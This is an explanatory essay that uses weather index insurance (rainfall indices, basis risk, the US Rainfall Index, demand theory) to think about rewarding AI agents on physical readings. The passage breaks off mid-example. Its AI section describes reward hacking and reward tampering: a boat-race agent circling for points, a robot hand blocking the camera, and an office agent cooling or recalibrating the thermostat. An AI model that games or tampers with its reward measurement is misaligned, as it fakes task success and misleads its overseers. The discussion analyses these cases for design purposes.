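# Rewarding AI agents on physical measurements: lessons from weather index insurance

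## How weather index insurance works and how AI agents are rewarded

Weather index insurance pays out based on a weather measurement, most often rainfall at a named weather station, rather than the policyholder's own loss. Its best-known customers are farmers in poorer countries, and much of its appeal is that insurers do not have to visit fields to assess crop losses. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can similarly reward a system based on a physical reading, such as a room's temperature or a building's electricity use. In both cases, the recipient may be able to change the measurement without suffering the loss or doing the task that the payment or reward was for.

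### One farmer, insured on her own losses

Suppose a farmer spends $50,000 on a season of rain-fed maize. Under ordinary insurance, called indemnity insurance, she pays a premium. After a bad season, an assessor walks the field and estimates her loss, and the insurer pays her according to that estimate.

This arrangement has two well-known weaknesses, both of which arise because the farmer knows far more about her farm than the insurer does. One is moral hazard, the change in behaviour that follows when someone else bears the cost of a loss. Weeding through a dry spell or rescuing half a damaged crop takes labour and money, and Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez (2022) point out in *Index Insurance and Basis Risk* that this effort reduces an insured farmer's payout. Moral hazard also includes fraud, such as causing a loss or exaggerating one. The assessor may not be able to detect any of this.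 Skees, Goes and Sullivan (2006) note in *Index Insurance for Weather Risk in Lower-Income Countries*, a primer for the US Agency for International Development, that when a policy covers many causes of loss, nobody can clearly tell whether the weather or poor management reduced the yield.

Adverse selection happens before the contract is signed, because farmers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. A farmer knows, for example, that her soil is sandy and dries out within a week. If the insurer charges the whole district one price, the policy is a bargain for farmers on poor soil, who buy it, and too expensive for farmers on good soil, who don't. The insurer ends up covering the riskiest farms at a price set for average ones.

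Insurers can spend money to limit both problems. Skees and colleagues split the price of weather insurance into seven parts, three of which exist only because the payout depends on the individual: gathering information about each applicant, monitoring how policyholders farm, and assessing losses afterwards. These costs are almost as high for a small policy as for a large one, so they add proportionally more to the price for the smallest farms. Even in the United States, farmers at the time of the primer paid only about 30 percent of the full cost of multiple-peril insurance, and subsidies covered the rest.

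### The same farmer, insured on rainfall

*Introduction to Weather Index Insurance*, a chapter of the World Bank's *Weather Index Insurance for Agriculture* (2011), defines index insurance as insurance that pays on the value of an index, a proxy for losses, instead of on each policyholder's assessed loss. The index is a measured quantity, in this case the season's total rainfall in millimetres, as reported by the station. The insurer uses a payout scale to find the amount due. This scale is the rule in the policy that turns each index value into a sum of money. Everyone who holds the same policy is paid at the same rate.

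Index insurance preserves the farmer's incentive to limit her losses. Suppose that in a drought she could still save $5,000 worth of maize by working through the heat. Under indemnity insurance, that $5,000 would be deducted from her claim, so she would gain nothing from the work. Under index insurance, she keeps the maize as well as the full payout, which is the same whatever she does. Adverse selection also shrinks, because she and the insurer can study the same rainfall history and her sandy soil doesn't affect what the insurer will owe.

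The World Bank chapter goes further and states that farmers "have no ability or incentive to influence the claim". The claim about incentive is too strong, because a farmer with $50,000 depending on a rain gauge has an obvious incentive to influence it. If all goes well, she lacks the means, and the chapter accordingly calls for weather stations secure enough to prevent tampering.

### A drought contract, worked through

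The World Bank guide illustrates the idea with a hypothetical drought contract, and Skees and colleagues had already worked the same contract out in full. The index is the total rainfall at a local station over the cropping season. The trigger, meaning the index value at which payment starts, is 100 mm. Payment reaches its maximum at 50 mm, and the sum insured is $50,000. For a season's rainfall R between 50 and 100 mm:

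payout = $50,000 × (100 − R) / (100 − 50) = $1,000 × (100 − R)

Each millimetre of rain missing below 100 mm therefore pays $1,000. A season with 80 mm pays $20,000, and one with 110 mm pays nothing. The payout reaches its maximum of $50,000 at 50 mm, so the farmer also receives $50,000 at 40 mm.

In one hypothetical season, the station records 80 mm of rain, the farm gets about the same, and the farmer loses $20,000 of her crop to low rainfall. The contract pays her $20,000, the same amount she would have received if an assessor had measured her loss perfectly. In another season, the station records 105 mm, but most of it falls in a few early storms and hardly any falls while the maize is flowering. She again loses $20,000, but the contract pays nothing because the season's total is above the trigger.

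The second season is an example of basis risk, the mismatch between what the index pays and what the policyholder lost. In this case it is a missed loss, a loss for which the index pays nothing. The mismatch can also favour the farmer, who may collect after a dry season that did not harm her crop. The World Bank chapter acknowledges that a single seasonal total is too crude, since dry spells at the wrong moment cut yields even when the total looks adequate, and insurers commonly divide the season into phases for that reason. Differences between farms also cause basis risk. A hillside may have its own microclimate, and neighbours may plant different varieties or manage them differently, so the same shortage of rain can ruin one crop and spare another.

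The mismatch is substantial, though its size depends on how it is measured. Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez cite studies from around the world in which the chance of a loss without a payout tends to lie between 16 and 36 percent. They also argue that some of the mismatch is unavoidable. An index that the farmer's actions don't affect cannot follow her losses perfectly, because those losses depend partly on her own seed and weeding. The mismatch that comes from distance or local weather is a more practical problem, and a nearer gauge might reduce it.

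*Reflections on Experience Gained* (2011), another chapter of the World Bank guide, concludes that farmers "actually want full indemnity." *Uncertain waters* (Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira, 2024) lists basis risk among the obstacles to parametric insurance, the wider family of policies that pay according to a measurement such as an earthquake's magnitude or a storm's wind speed. It cites estimates that parametric premiums totaled $14.8 billion to $18 billion in 2023, around 0.8 percent of property and casualty premiums worldwide. Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez think the price of the policies is a greater obstacle than basis risk, but their case rests on a theoretical model and a simulation and has yet to be tested in field trials.

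### How an AI agent earns reward

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by repeatedly observing its surroundings and acting on them. It might move a robot arm, run a building's cooling system or operate a computer. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as repeated trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. In the paper's example, a household robot learning to put away a mug receives positive reward for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, which here means a rule for what to do in each situation, not an insurance contract.

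An agent's reward is a number that determines which behaviour the algorithm strengthens. The word "reward" can mislead, because the agent receives nothing it can spend, unlike a farmer who receives an insurance payout. The comparison with insurance still holds, because the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour raised the number, whether or not the designer intended it.

Scoring can continue after training, while the agent is at work. An operator may use the results to train the agent further, to decide whether to keep it, or only to tell it what score to aim for. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to keep learning from their results for months or years. They want these agents to learn from "grounded rewards", which come from the environment rather than from a person's opinion of an action before its consequences are known. A health assistant's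 reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels. An agent working on global warming might be rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide. They argue that a human judge limits performance because the agent can't discover strategies that the judge fails to appreciate.

A physical reading that determines an agent's reward stands in for a goal, much as rainfall stands in for a lost harvest, and it can fail to match the goal in the same way. For example, a lower resting heart rate often goes with better health, but some drugs lower it too. Silver and Sutton anticipate this problem and propose that users' feedback should gradually correct which signals count and how they combine. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their essay, accepts that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents but strongly disputes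 that anyone already knows how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that does not serve the goal the reward stands for. The standard example, which Dharna and colleagues retell, comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The researchers rewarded the agent on the game's score and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon and circled there, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

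*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, even without task-specific training, leading language models systematically scored high on the reward they could observe while doing worse on safety objectives hidden from them.

### Three ways to move a thermostat

When a reward depends on a physical indicator, it helps to ask exactly what the agent changed. Suppose an agent controls the cooling of an office on a summer afternoon. The air at people's desks is 27 °C, and the agent earns reward for bringing the wall thermostat's reading down to 21 °C. It can do this in three ways.

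| Route | What the agent does | Air at the desks | Air at the thermostat | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Cools the whole office | 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C |
| Side | Aims one cold vent at the thermostat | 27 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C |
| Measurement | Shifts the sensor's calibration by six degrees | 27 °C | 27 °C | 21 °C |

The intended route moves the indicator by doing the work the agent was meant to do. The side route changes the measured quantity, here the air temperature at the sensor, without serving the goal. A technician who held a second thermometer beside the thermostat would find nothing wrong. The measurement route changes the reading or the record but not the measured quantity, so the same check would expose it. Both the side route and the measurement route are reward hacking. The measurement route is also reward tampering, which means interfering with how the reward is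 measured or computed.

These boundaries are slightly blurry. A vent that cools the thermostat and the two nearest desks does part of the intended work, and if the agent keeps widening the stream of cold air, it eventually cools the whole office as intended.

Real cases fit the scheme reasonably well. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects while people judged its success through a single camera. It learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This is a measurement route, because the hand changed the picture without moving the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that let the judges estimate depth. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) study the same kind of failure in language models that grade their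 own work. They use "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement instead of doing the task, and they identify formal conditions under which controlling the reward signal yields strictly more reward than honest effort.

The other case comes from an electronics laboratory. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best scorers, to find a circuit that would generate a steady 25 kHz wave. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The circuit was a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. This is closer to a side route, because the output was real and nobody had tampered with the scoring instrument. The instrument sampled for only two milliseconds, though, which made the signal look stable. Dharna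 and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking occurs. But the circuit does show that a search process with access to physical hardware can exploit influences on the reading that its designers never listed.

Under a well-made drought contract, the farmer cannot influence the measurement that determines her payout, because she cannot control the rain over the station and a secure gauge keeps her from tampering with the record. The office agent must be able to influence its measurement, because it could not learn from a reward that its work did not affect. How much of what insurers have learned about paying on measurements still applies when the recipient can change the reading and is supposed to?

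## Choosing an index the policyholder cannot move

An insurer's choice of what to measure, made before it sells a policy, largely determines how much the policyholder can influence the index. A reading from the farm follows the farmer's loss closely but she can change it, while a reading from too far away for her to change may have little to do with her harvest. Insurers have tried half a dozen kinds of index between those extremes.

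### Seven properties of a good index

*Introduction to Weather Index Insurance* lists seven properties that a weather variable needs before it can serve as an index. The variable should be easy to observe and measure, and its readings should be objective, transparent and consistent from year to year. Outsiders should be able to check the readings, and the results should arrive promptly. The weather should also affect a wide area at once. The guide includes a separate requirement that the variable correlate strongly with the loss.

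Three of these properties limit the farmer's influence on the index. An objective reading leaves no assessor for the farmer to persuade. If others can verify the reading independently, a forgery may be discovered. And if the weather covers a wide area, no single farm has much effect on it. The guide includes this last property mainly because a drought across a whole district affects both the station and the field, while hail or fire may hit only one of them. But a wide area is also the main safeguard against the farmer changing the index. If an inspector weighed a single farm's harvest every year, the measurement could satisfy the other six properties, and the farmer could still lower the result by not weeding.

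Consistency matters for pricing because insurers estimate the chance of a payout from past readings, and the guide recommends about 30 years of daily data. Ease of measurement keeps the policy cheap, and timely reporting and transparency help buyers trust it. Timely reporting can be hard to achieve. Flournoy (2025) announced the rainfall index for August and September on December 10 in *2025 Crop Year Rainfall Index Aug*, a notice to US crop insurers, and gave insurers 60 more days to pay. A rancher who bought extra hay in September might therefore have waited until February for the money. Transparency can also help buyers cheat, because naming the weather station in the policy shows them which gauge to cover.

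The list omits the requirement that the policyholder be unable to affect the variable. *Index-based weather insurance for developing countries* (Carter, de Janvry and colleagues, 2014) includes it and applies it to the insurer as well, because an insurer that ran its own rain gauges would have a reason to report rain. The usual solution is what *Weather Index Insurance and Climate Change* (Collier, Skees and Barnett, 2009) calls an objective third-party index, such as a reading from a public weather service.

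### From the farm's own yield to the Pacific Ocean

The table runs roughly from the most movable index to the least.

| Index | What a policyholder would have to do to move it | Who usually measures it | How closely it follows her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farm's own yield | Neglect the crop or hide part of the harvest | The insurer's assessor | Almost exactly |
| Average yield in the area | Get many neighbours to neglect their crops, or corrupt the survey | Government statisticians | Well in a bad year for everyone, poorly when one farm has trouble |
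| Rainfall at one station | Cover the gauge or bribe the observer | The weather service | Fairly well close to the station, if drought is the main danger |
| Rainfall averaged over a grid cell | Interfere with gauges without the weather service noticing | The weather service | Much the same, with local differences blurred |
| Greenness seen by satellite | Overgraze or plough much of the area | A space or weather agency | Better for pasture than for grain |
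| Pacific sea-surface temperature | Nothing she did would work | The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Loosely, through floods across a whole region |

In 1949, the agricultural economist Harold Halcrow proposed insuring farmers on the average yield of their area. Such an index is attractive because, as Carter and colleagues point out, it covers pests, disease and every kind of bad weather, while one farm barely affects it. Suppose an area has 500 equal farms, each with a $50,000 crop, and the policy pays each farm $1,000 for every percent the average yield falls below the trigger. If the average is already below the trigger and one farmer lets half her crop die, she loses $25,000 but lowers the average by only 0.1 percent, which brings her an extra $100.

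That protection depends on the farmer having a small share of the area. A landowner with 40 percent of the area could lower the average by 20 percent by letting half of his crop die, and he would recover $20,000 of every $25,000 he lost. With more than half of the area, he would make a profit. Neighbours who agreed to neglect their fields together could do the same, although each would do better by secretly breaking the agreement and collecting both a good harvest and the payout.

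Nothing a farmer does in her field changes the rainfall, so she can manipulate a rainfall index only by tampering with the gauge or its record, and some US ranchers did tamper with gauges. In return, she gives up a good deal of coverage. A rainfall index doesn't measure pest damage, and the World Bank chapter rules it out for irrigated crops, which can thrive in a drought.

People on the ground can partly control satellite greenness, because their animals eat the grass. Their influence depends on the size of the area measured. An earlier US policy based on vegetation used grid cells of 8 by 8 kilometres, or about 16,000 acres. One large ranch can fill a cell of that size, and its owner could in principle make the cell look browner by grazing it hard. This would ruin the owner's own pasture, so the incentive is weak unless the policy pays generously.

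Among the indices the policyholder cannot move, the one that correlates best with losses may not be the best choice. *A Better Trigger* (Teh and Woolnough, 2019) shows that a higher correlation doesn't necessarily make an index better for a farmer who dislikes risk. Correlation reflects ordinary years as well as terrible ones. A farmer who could absorb a small loss but not a ruined harvest may prefer an index that is reliable in the worst years, even if it is mediocre in most others.

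### The US Rainfall Index

The US Department of Agriculture's Rainfall Index insurance pays ranchers, beekeepers and others when rain over their area falls below its long-term average. Its main policy covers pasture, rangeland and forage. RightRisk News' *Pasture, Rangeland, Forage Insurance* (2025) reports participation of over 296 million acres in 2024, more than double the 2019 figure.

The programme divides the country into cells a quarter of a degree of latitude by a quarter of a degree of longitude, which Keeler's *Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage Insurance* (2026) gives as about 17 by 12 miles. It also divides the year into 11 overlapping two-month intervals, from January–February to November–December, and the rancher chooses at least two. For each cell and interval, the average rainfall since 1948 counts as 100. The rancher chooses a coverage level between 70 and 90 percent, which sets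 the trigger. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Rainfall Index Plan Common Policy, Basic Provisions* (2026) defines an insurable loss as "When the final grid index is less than your trigger grid index," so the condition of the rancher's grass does not affect whether there is an insurable loss.

The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index Insurance Standards Handbook* (2026) has an example of a rancher with 1,000 acres of grazing land in a county where the standard value is $20 an acre. He chooses 90 percent coverage and a productivity factor of 120 percent, because he thinks his land is better than average. His protection is therefore:

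$20 × 0.90 × 1.20 × 1,000 acres = $21,600

He puts 60 percent of it, $12,960, on April–May and 40 percent, $8,640, on July–August. If the April–May index comes in at 72, it is 18 points, or one fifth, below his trigger of 90, so he receives one fifth of $12,960, which is $2,592. If the July–August index comes in at 95, he gets nothing for that interval, even if the dry spring has already killed the grass. Under the handbook, there is no loss adjustment, so nobody visits the ranch to assess the damage.

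A rancher would find it difficult to manipulate this index. Under the method in the handbook, NOAA's Climate Prediction Center calculated each day's rainfall for a cell from at least four reporting stations near its centre, some of which might lie outside the cell. It did not use readings from a rancher's own gauge. The stations could change from day to day, and even the Risk Management Agency, which runs the programme, did not know which ones had been used.

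Averaging across stations protects the index less than one might expect. If four stations have equal weight and one records no rain for two months, an index that should have been 100 comes out at 75, which is low enough to trigger a payout at 90 percent coverage. The changing choice of stations and the weather service's quality checks probably protect the index more than averaging does.

From the 2027 crop year, most of the programme's policies will switch to rainfall data from the National Centers for Environmental Information, another part of NOAA. The USDA Risk Management Agency (2026) made the change after producers and agents complained about the old data, which required special software to open. They will be able to look up the new data in a spreadsheet. The agency found that overall loss ratios, meaning payouts relative to premiums, would have been nearly identical under either source.

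The choice of data can still decide whether an individual rancher gets paid. Benami, Ramanujan and Cecil (2025), in *Rain check*, simulated the programme in Texas from 2012 to 2023 using rainfall estimates at five times finer resolution. Payout decisions differed in 13 percent of cases, and payouts were between 46 and 83 percent of those under the original data. The difference could be worth tens of millions of dollars a year. By choosing the data, the agency can shift the index more than any rancher can.

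### What the rancher still controls

The payout depends on the acreage the rancher reports as well as on the index. The handbook's example of a clear reporting error is a policyholder who writes 871.0 acres instead of 87.1. Such an error would multiply any payout by ten with no change in the rainfall. Insurers therefore still conduct audits, although they no longer use an assessor, and policyholders need records to support the acreage they report.

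Ranchers also choose which months to insure. The handbook advises them to pick months when their grass needs rain, but someone who cares only about payouts might choose differently. The government pays 51 to 59 percent of the premium, according to Keeler, which makes it tempting to treat the policy as a bet. RightRisk News reports that from 2019 to 2024 producers received $2.19 for every $1 they paid. With the subsidy, each $1 from a rancher corresponds to a total premium of $2.04 to $2.44, so payouts roughly equaled total premiums. The gain therefore came from the subsidy and doesn't show that ranchers have outsmarted the index.

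The subsidy has attracted people with little interest in insuring pasture. *Rainfall Index (RI) and Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage (PRF) Guidance*, a memo from Swanson, the head of the Risk Management Agency, describes outside firms that pay a rancher's premium in exchange for a share of the payouts. If the payouts don't cover the premium, the firm bears the difference, so the rancher risks nothing. The agency considers these deals illegal and has referred several cases to the department's inspector general. The memo also clarifies that wild horses do not count as livestock.

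For 2027, anyone insuring land for grazing must also have a stake in enough livestock to equal at least 25 percent of the average stocking rate for those acres (Flournoy, 2026, *Rainfall Index Crop Insurance Policy Changes*). This makes it more likely that a policyholder who collects after a dry spring has animals to feed, but it does not affect the index.

### Livestock in northern Kenya and El Niño in Peru

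In northern Kenya, droughts kill the cattle, camels, sheep and goats that make up most of a herding family's wealth. Counting dead animals would be expensive across a large and thinly populated area, and a herder could neglect a weak animal or hide a healthy one. The index-based livestock insurance that researchers launched there in 2010 instead used satellites to measure how strongly plants absorb sunlight, which indicates how green the land is. The designers compared past greenness with records of livestock deaths and derived a formula that predicts what share of the animals in an area will die. The original policy paid out when the predicted share exceeded 15 percent.

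A herder cannot change the index's forecast of livestock losses by letting her own goats starve. Many herders together could change it by stripping the pasture, but they would starve their own animals in doing so. The drawback of such an index is that it cannot detect disease or theft, and its predictions often differed from what families lost.

Mongolia's policy, which Carter and colleagues list as starting in 2006, pays on a district's average livestock losses, much as a crop policy can pay on average yield. This index counts deaths from any cause. It depends on an honest count of the animals and on no herder owning enough of the district's stock to move the average.

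During an El Niño, warm water in the Pacific brings torrential rain and catastrophic floods to northern Peru. Farmers lose crops, roads wash away, and borrowers can't repay their loans. The World Bank chapter describes a pilot policy for rural microfinance institutions, which lend small sums to people whom ordinary banks rarely serve. The policy bases its payouts on the sea-surface temperature that NOAA measures in the Pacific.

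No lender in northern Peru can change the ocean temperature this index measures, so the index is probably as hard to manipulate as any in use. It would be a poor index for a single farmer, whose field might stay dry while the next valley floods. It suits a lender with thousands of borrowers across the region much better, because the lender cares about total defaults, and the differences between valleys partly average out. The choice of customer therefore partly determines how remote a useful index can be.

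### When an interested party does the counting

The World Bank's pandemic bonds used a less secure kind of index. The bank sold them in 2017 to raise money for poor countries in the event of a severe outbreak. Investors received interest but could lose some or all of their money if an outbreak crossed certain thresholds, including those for reported deaths and spread across borders. In 2020, the bonds and related contracts paid out about $196 million for COVID-19.

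The case and death figures came from the World Health Organization, but it relied largely on reports from national governments, some of which were eligible for the money. A health ministry could also change the count by testing more or fewer people, even if the epidemic itself had not changed.

A government seems more likely to underreport an epidemic than to invent one for a share of $196 million, because news of an outbreak scares off tourists and trading partners. A country with few laboratories would also report few cases however many people fell ill, and it would be among the countries that most needed the payout. Disease counts depend on the health system that the money is supposed to help, whereas rain gauges work equally well in rich and poor countries as long as somebody maintains them.

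### Buying after the forecast

A buyer who can't move the index may still be able to predict it. Teh and Woolnough call this intertemporal adverse selection, because buyers wait to see a forecast that the insurer did not have when it set the price. Unlike ordinary adverse selection, it can remain after an insurer switches to an index.

Suppose a policy pays $50,000 in a drought. Forecasters expect a dry season in one year out of five, and in those years the chance of a payout is 40 percent. In the other four years it is 5 percent. The average chance is:

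0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

A fair premium, before expenses, is therefore $6,000. A farmer who buys every year gets back, on average, what she pays in premiums. One who buys only after a drought forecast pays the same $6,000 for an expected payout of $20,000, so the insurer loses an average of $14,000 on each such policy. If the insurer raises the price to cover those losses, farmers who buy every year will start to leave.

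The usual remedy is to close sales before useful forecasts appear. Teh and Woolnough warn that closing early is especially important where El Niño drives the weather, because conditions become predictable once an episode has begun. In Peru, a lender who could wait until the ocean was already warming would be buying insurance when the outcome was almost known.

The US programme closes to buyers well before most of the months it covers. For 2026, buyers had to choose their cell, coverage level and months by December 1, 2025. New buyers can't cancel during their first crop year, even if heavy rain is forecast. Anyone insuring July–August therefore had to decide at least seven months before the first day that counts.

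For January–February, it leaves one month. A rancher in late November can look at a winter forecast before deciding how much to stake on that interval. Keeler gives 60 percent as the most a rancher can put on one interval, but Flournoy's 2026 memo caps January–February at 25 percent starting with the 2027 crop year. The memo does not give a reason, but the cap more than halves the amount anyone can bet on a winter forecast. It also reduces the number of ranchers who insure mainly against a lack of rain in months when little grass grows.

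Early deadlines are inconvenient for honest buyers too. A farmer may have to pay months before planting, when she has little cash and hasn't yet decided what to grow.

### Whether insured farmers keep working

Index insurance should leave the farmer's reward for effort intact, and several field studies have looked at how insured farmers behave.

*Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints* (2014) reports experiments that Dean Karlan and colleagues ran in northern Ghana. In the first year, they randomly assigned maize farmers to receive cash, free rainfall insurance, both, or neither. Farmers with insurance spent about 13 percent more on cultivation. Cash alone had much less effect, which suggests that fear of a bad season had limited the farmers' spending more than a shortage of money had.

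Carter and colleagues describe an experiment in India in which Mobarak and Rosenzweig offered rainfall insurance to randomly chosen cultivators. Insured cultivators switched to riskier production methods with higher yields. This benefited the cultivators but made demand for farm labour less steady, which hurt the workers they hired. When the researchers offered the workers the same insurance, the supply of labour responded less to the weather and wages became more stable.

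Both results run against the usual worry about moral hazard. Insured farmers invested more in their fields, and the extra risk they took did not raise what the insurer owed, because payouts depended only on rain. But spending and choice of methods are imperfect measures of effort, since a farmer can buy more fertiliser and still skip the weeding. Neither experiment compared index insurance with indemnity insurance, so they can't show how much an indemnity policy would have reduced effort.

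The same review summarises work by Janzen and Carter, who found that after a drought in northern Kenya, poorer households with livestock insurance were less likely to cut back on food and other consumption, while richer ones were less likely to sell their assets. Insured families also depended less on food aid. According to the review, there are few rigorous evaluations overall, and most farmers who could have bought index insurance did not.

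Subsidies can weaken good incentives even when nobody can move the index. Collier and colleagues warn that if a government pays a fixed share of every premium, farmers may keep investing in crops or places that a changing climate is making unsustainable. An unsubsidised premium rises as droughts become more common, which gives farmers a reason to change what they grow.

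## Measuring the basis risk that remains

Even when farmers can't manipulate the index, they may get no payout after a ruined harvest. For years, hardly anyone measured how often this happened. In *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014) reported finding no earlier study from a developing country that estimated the mismatch between payouts and losses for individual households. Part of the reason is that insurers can set prices from the history of the index alone and, because policyholders can't cheat, have little reason to find out what they lost. Not assessing losses makes index insurance cheaper, but it also leaves insurers without the data to tell whether the insurance works.

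### Where the mismatch comes from

Distance from the weather station is the most familiar cause of basis risk. Carter and colleagues describe a farmer whose crop dies of drought while rain falls on the station, so she loses both her harvest and her premium. Researchers who lack records of individual losses sometimes use distance as a stand-in for basis risk. Mobarak and Rosenzweig did so in India, where farmers who believed they lived farther from the rain gauge bought less insurance, according to Jensen and colleagues.

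A second cause is a poor formula for turning weather into losses. The formula has to assume a particular crop, soil and way of farming, so it estimates losses poorly for a farmer who grows something else. The timing of rain also causes errors, as in the season when 105 mm fell mostly before the maize flowered. A policy that starts counting rain on a fixed date will misestimate the losses of a farmer who planted three weeks late.

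Finally, many losses have nothing to do with the weather that the index measures. *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection* (Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo, 2016) gives the example of Angela, a maize farmer in northern Ghana who pays 100 cedis for 1,000 cedis of drought cover. Locusts damage her crop, and floods then destroy what is left. The index correctly shows no drought, so she gets no payout and still owes the loan she took out for seed and fertiliser.

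Whether Angela's policy failed depends on what it was for. Morsink and colleagues use "insured peril basis risk" for the mismatch between payouts and losses from the named danger, and "production smoothing basis risk" for the mismatch between payouts and all farming losses. Angela's season counts only towards production smoothing basis risk. An insurer that sold drought policies in a district where floods do most of the damage could have no insured peril basis risk and still protect very few farmers.

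A better gauge or formula can remove only part of the basis risk. *Index Insurance for Managing Climate-Related Agricultural Risk* (de Nicola and Hill, 2011) divides basis risk into shared losses that the index misses and losses that strike one household alone, such as when illness keeps a farmer out of her field. No index for a whole area can cover the second kind. Carter and colleagues cite estimates that individual shocks make up 42 percent of the risk to smallholders' yields in northern Nigeria and 46 percent in Burkina Faso.

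### One hundred seasons

Suppose a farmer loses 100 in 20 out of 100 seasons and nothing in the rest. The index also pays 100 in 20 seasons, but not always the same ones.

| | Index pays 100 | Index pays nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loses 100 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| She loses nothing | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Losses and payouts coincide in 14 percent of seasons. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. The correlation is therefore:

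(0.14 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.625

The policy still misses 6 of the 20 losses, or 30 percent. Payouts average 20 a season, so the fair price is 20. If the insurer adds 30 percent for expenses and profit, the premium is 26.

| Season | Number of seasons | Result without insurance | Result with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payout | 74 | 0 | −26 |
| Loss and payout | 14 | −100 | −26 |
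| Loss, no payout | 6 | −100 | −126 |
| No loss, but a payout | 6 | 0 | +74 |

The policy cuts the number of disastrous seasons from 20 to 6. But it makes those six seasons worse, and in six others it pays her when she has lost nothing. The standard deviation of her results, a measure of how widely they vary, falls only from 40 to about 35. Indemnity insurance at the same price would leave her at −26 every season.

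### Why a very cautious farmer may buy nothing

*A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2016) uses a model with these four kinds of season to explain who should buy. A farmer so cautious that she cares only about her worst possible result would buy no index cover, even if a subsidy cut the premium to almost nothing, because any amount makes that result worse. Her worst result is −100 without insurance, −113 with half cover and −126 with full cover. She would buy full indemnity insurance, which would improve her worst result from −100 to −26.

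A farmer who doesn't mind risk at all won't buy either, because the policy lowers her average result from −20 to −26. Only people between these extremes should buy. For farmers whose attitude to risk doesn't change with their wealth, Clarke derives a formula for the best amount of cover. With the numbers from the 100 seasons, it becomes:

cover = (1/g) × ln[(0.7 + 0.3e⁻ᵍ) / (1.3e⁻ᵍ + 0.105)]

Here g is the farmer's degree of risk aversion multiplied by the size of the loss, and a negative result means no cover. To make g easier to interpret, the table also shows the most she would pay to avoid a coin toss that costs her 100 on tails. Someone indifferent to risk would pay 50.

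| g | Most she would pay to avoid the coin toss | Best cover, as a share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 50–56 | None |
| 1 | 62 | 33% |
| 2.4 | 75 | 49% |
| 5 | 86 | 36% |
| 10 | 93 | 19% |
| 20 | 97 | 9% |

Even the keenest buyer insures less than half her loss. Buyers more cautious than she is insure even less, because they worry more about the six seasons in which they would pay the premium and also lose the crop.

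The theory also shows when nobody who dislikes risk should buy. The test is the average payout in loss seasons divided by the premium, which in the example is 70/26, or about 2.7. If the ratio is 1 or less, the policy is useless as protection, because on average the farmer gains nothing from it even in her bad seasons. That would happen here at a premium of 70, or 3.5 times the fair price. Some real policies are that expensive. In the 2011 working-paper version, Clarke cites one estimate that unsubsidised rainfall policies in India cost 3.4 times the fair price on average, and another that found multiples between 1.75 and 5.26 for seven products.

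The working paper then applies the theory to maize policies from 31 subdistricts of an unnamed developing country. Clarke paired average yields from 1999 to 2007 with the payouts the policies would have made. Across all 261 pairs, the average payout was 29.7 percent of the maximum. Across the 13 worst harvests it was 52 percent, but there would have been no payout for five of them, including the third, fourth and fifth worst. At 1.75 times the fair price or more, no risk-averse farmer should have bought any cover. At 25 percent above the fair price, the buyers in Clarke's main calculation should have insured at most 2.7 percent of their largest possible loss. The yields were averages for whole subdistricts, so the payouts probably matched a single farm's yields less closely.

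These results offer a new explanation for the low demand for rainfall insurance. In trials in two Indian states, only 5 to 10 percent of households bought it, and the most risk-averse were especially reluctant. Clarke shows that even a well-informed farmer with cash might refuse it. He accepts that distrust, poor understanding and a lack of cash, which other economists had blamed, also play a part.

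Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez object that Clarke lets the farmer choose how much cover to buy but not the trigger. They show that a risk-averse farmer may prefer a policy that pays only after severe weather, even if it misses more losses, because the premium is lower. If the index paid 100 in only five seasons, the premium with the same markup would be 6.5 and the farmer's worst result would be −106.5. This policy still wouldn't attract a farmer who cares only about the worst case, but it might attract one who is merely very cautious.

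Two newer theoretical papers compare an index policy with indemnity insurance rather than with no insurance. Avanzi, Falden and Steffensen (2025), in *When Indemnity Insurance Fails*, consider a household with so little to spend that it can afford indemnity insurance only with a deductible so large that the policy hardly ever helps. A small fixed payment after each disaster may serve this household better, but the advantage disappears as the budget grows. Their main model assumes that the fixed payment arrives whenever a disaster strikes, so it leaves out the missed losses behind Clarke's result. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints*, also account for payment delays. An index policy can pay within days, while indemnity claims take longer, so a buyer who urgently needs cash may accept a larger mismatch between payment and loss.

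### Better tests than correlation

A small example illustrates Teh and Woolnough's warning about correlation. A hypothetical farm loses 100 in 4 seasons out of 100, 50 in another 30, and nothing in the remaining 66. Its owner can choose between two policies, both sold at 30 percent above the fair price.

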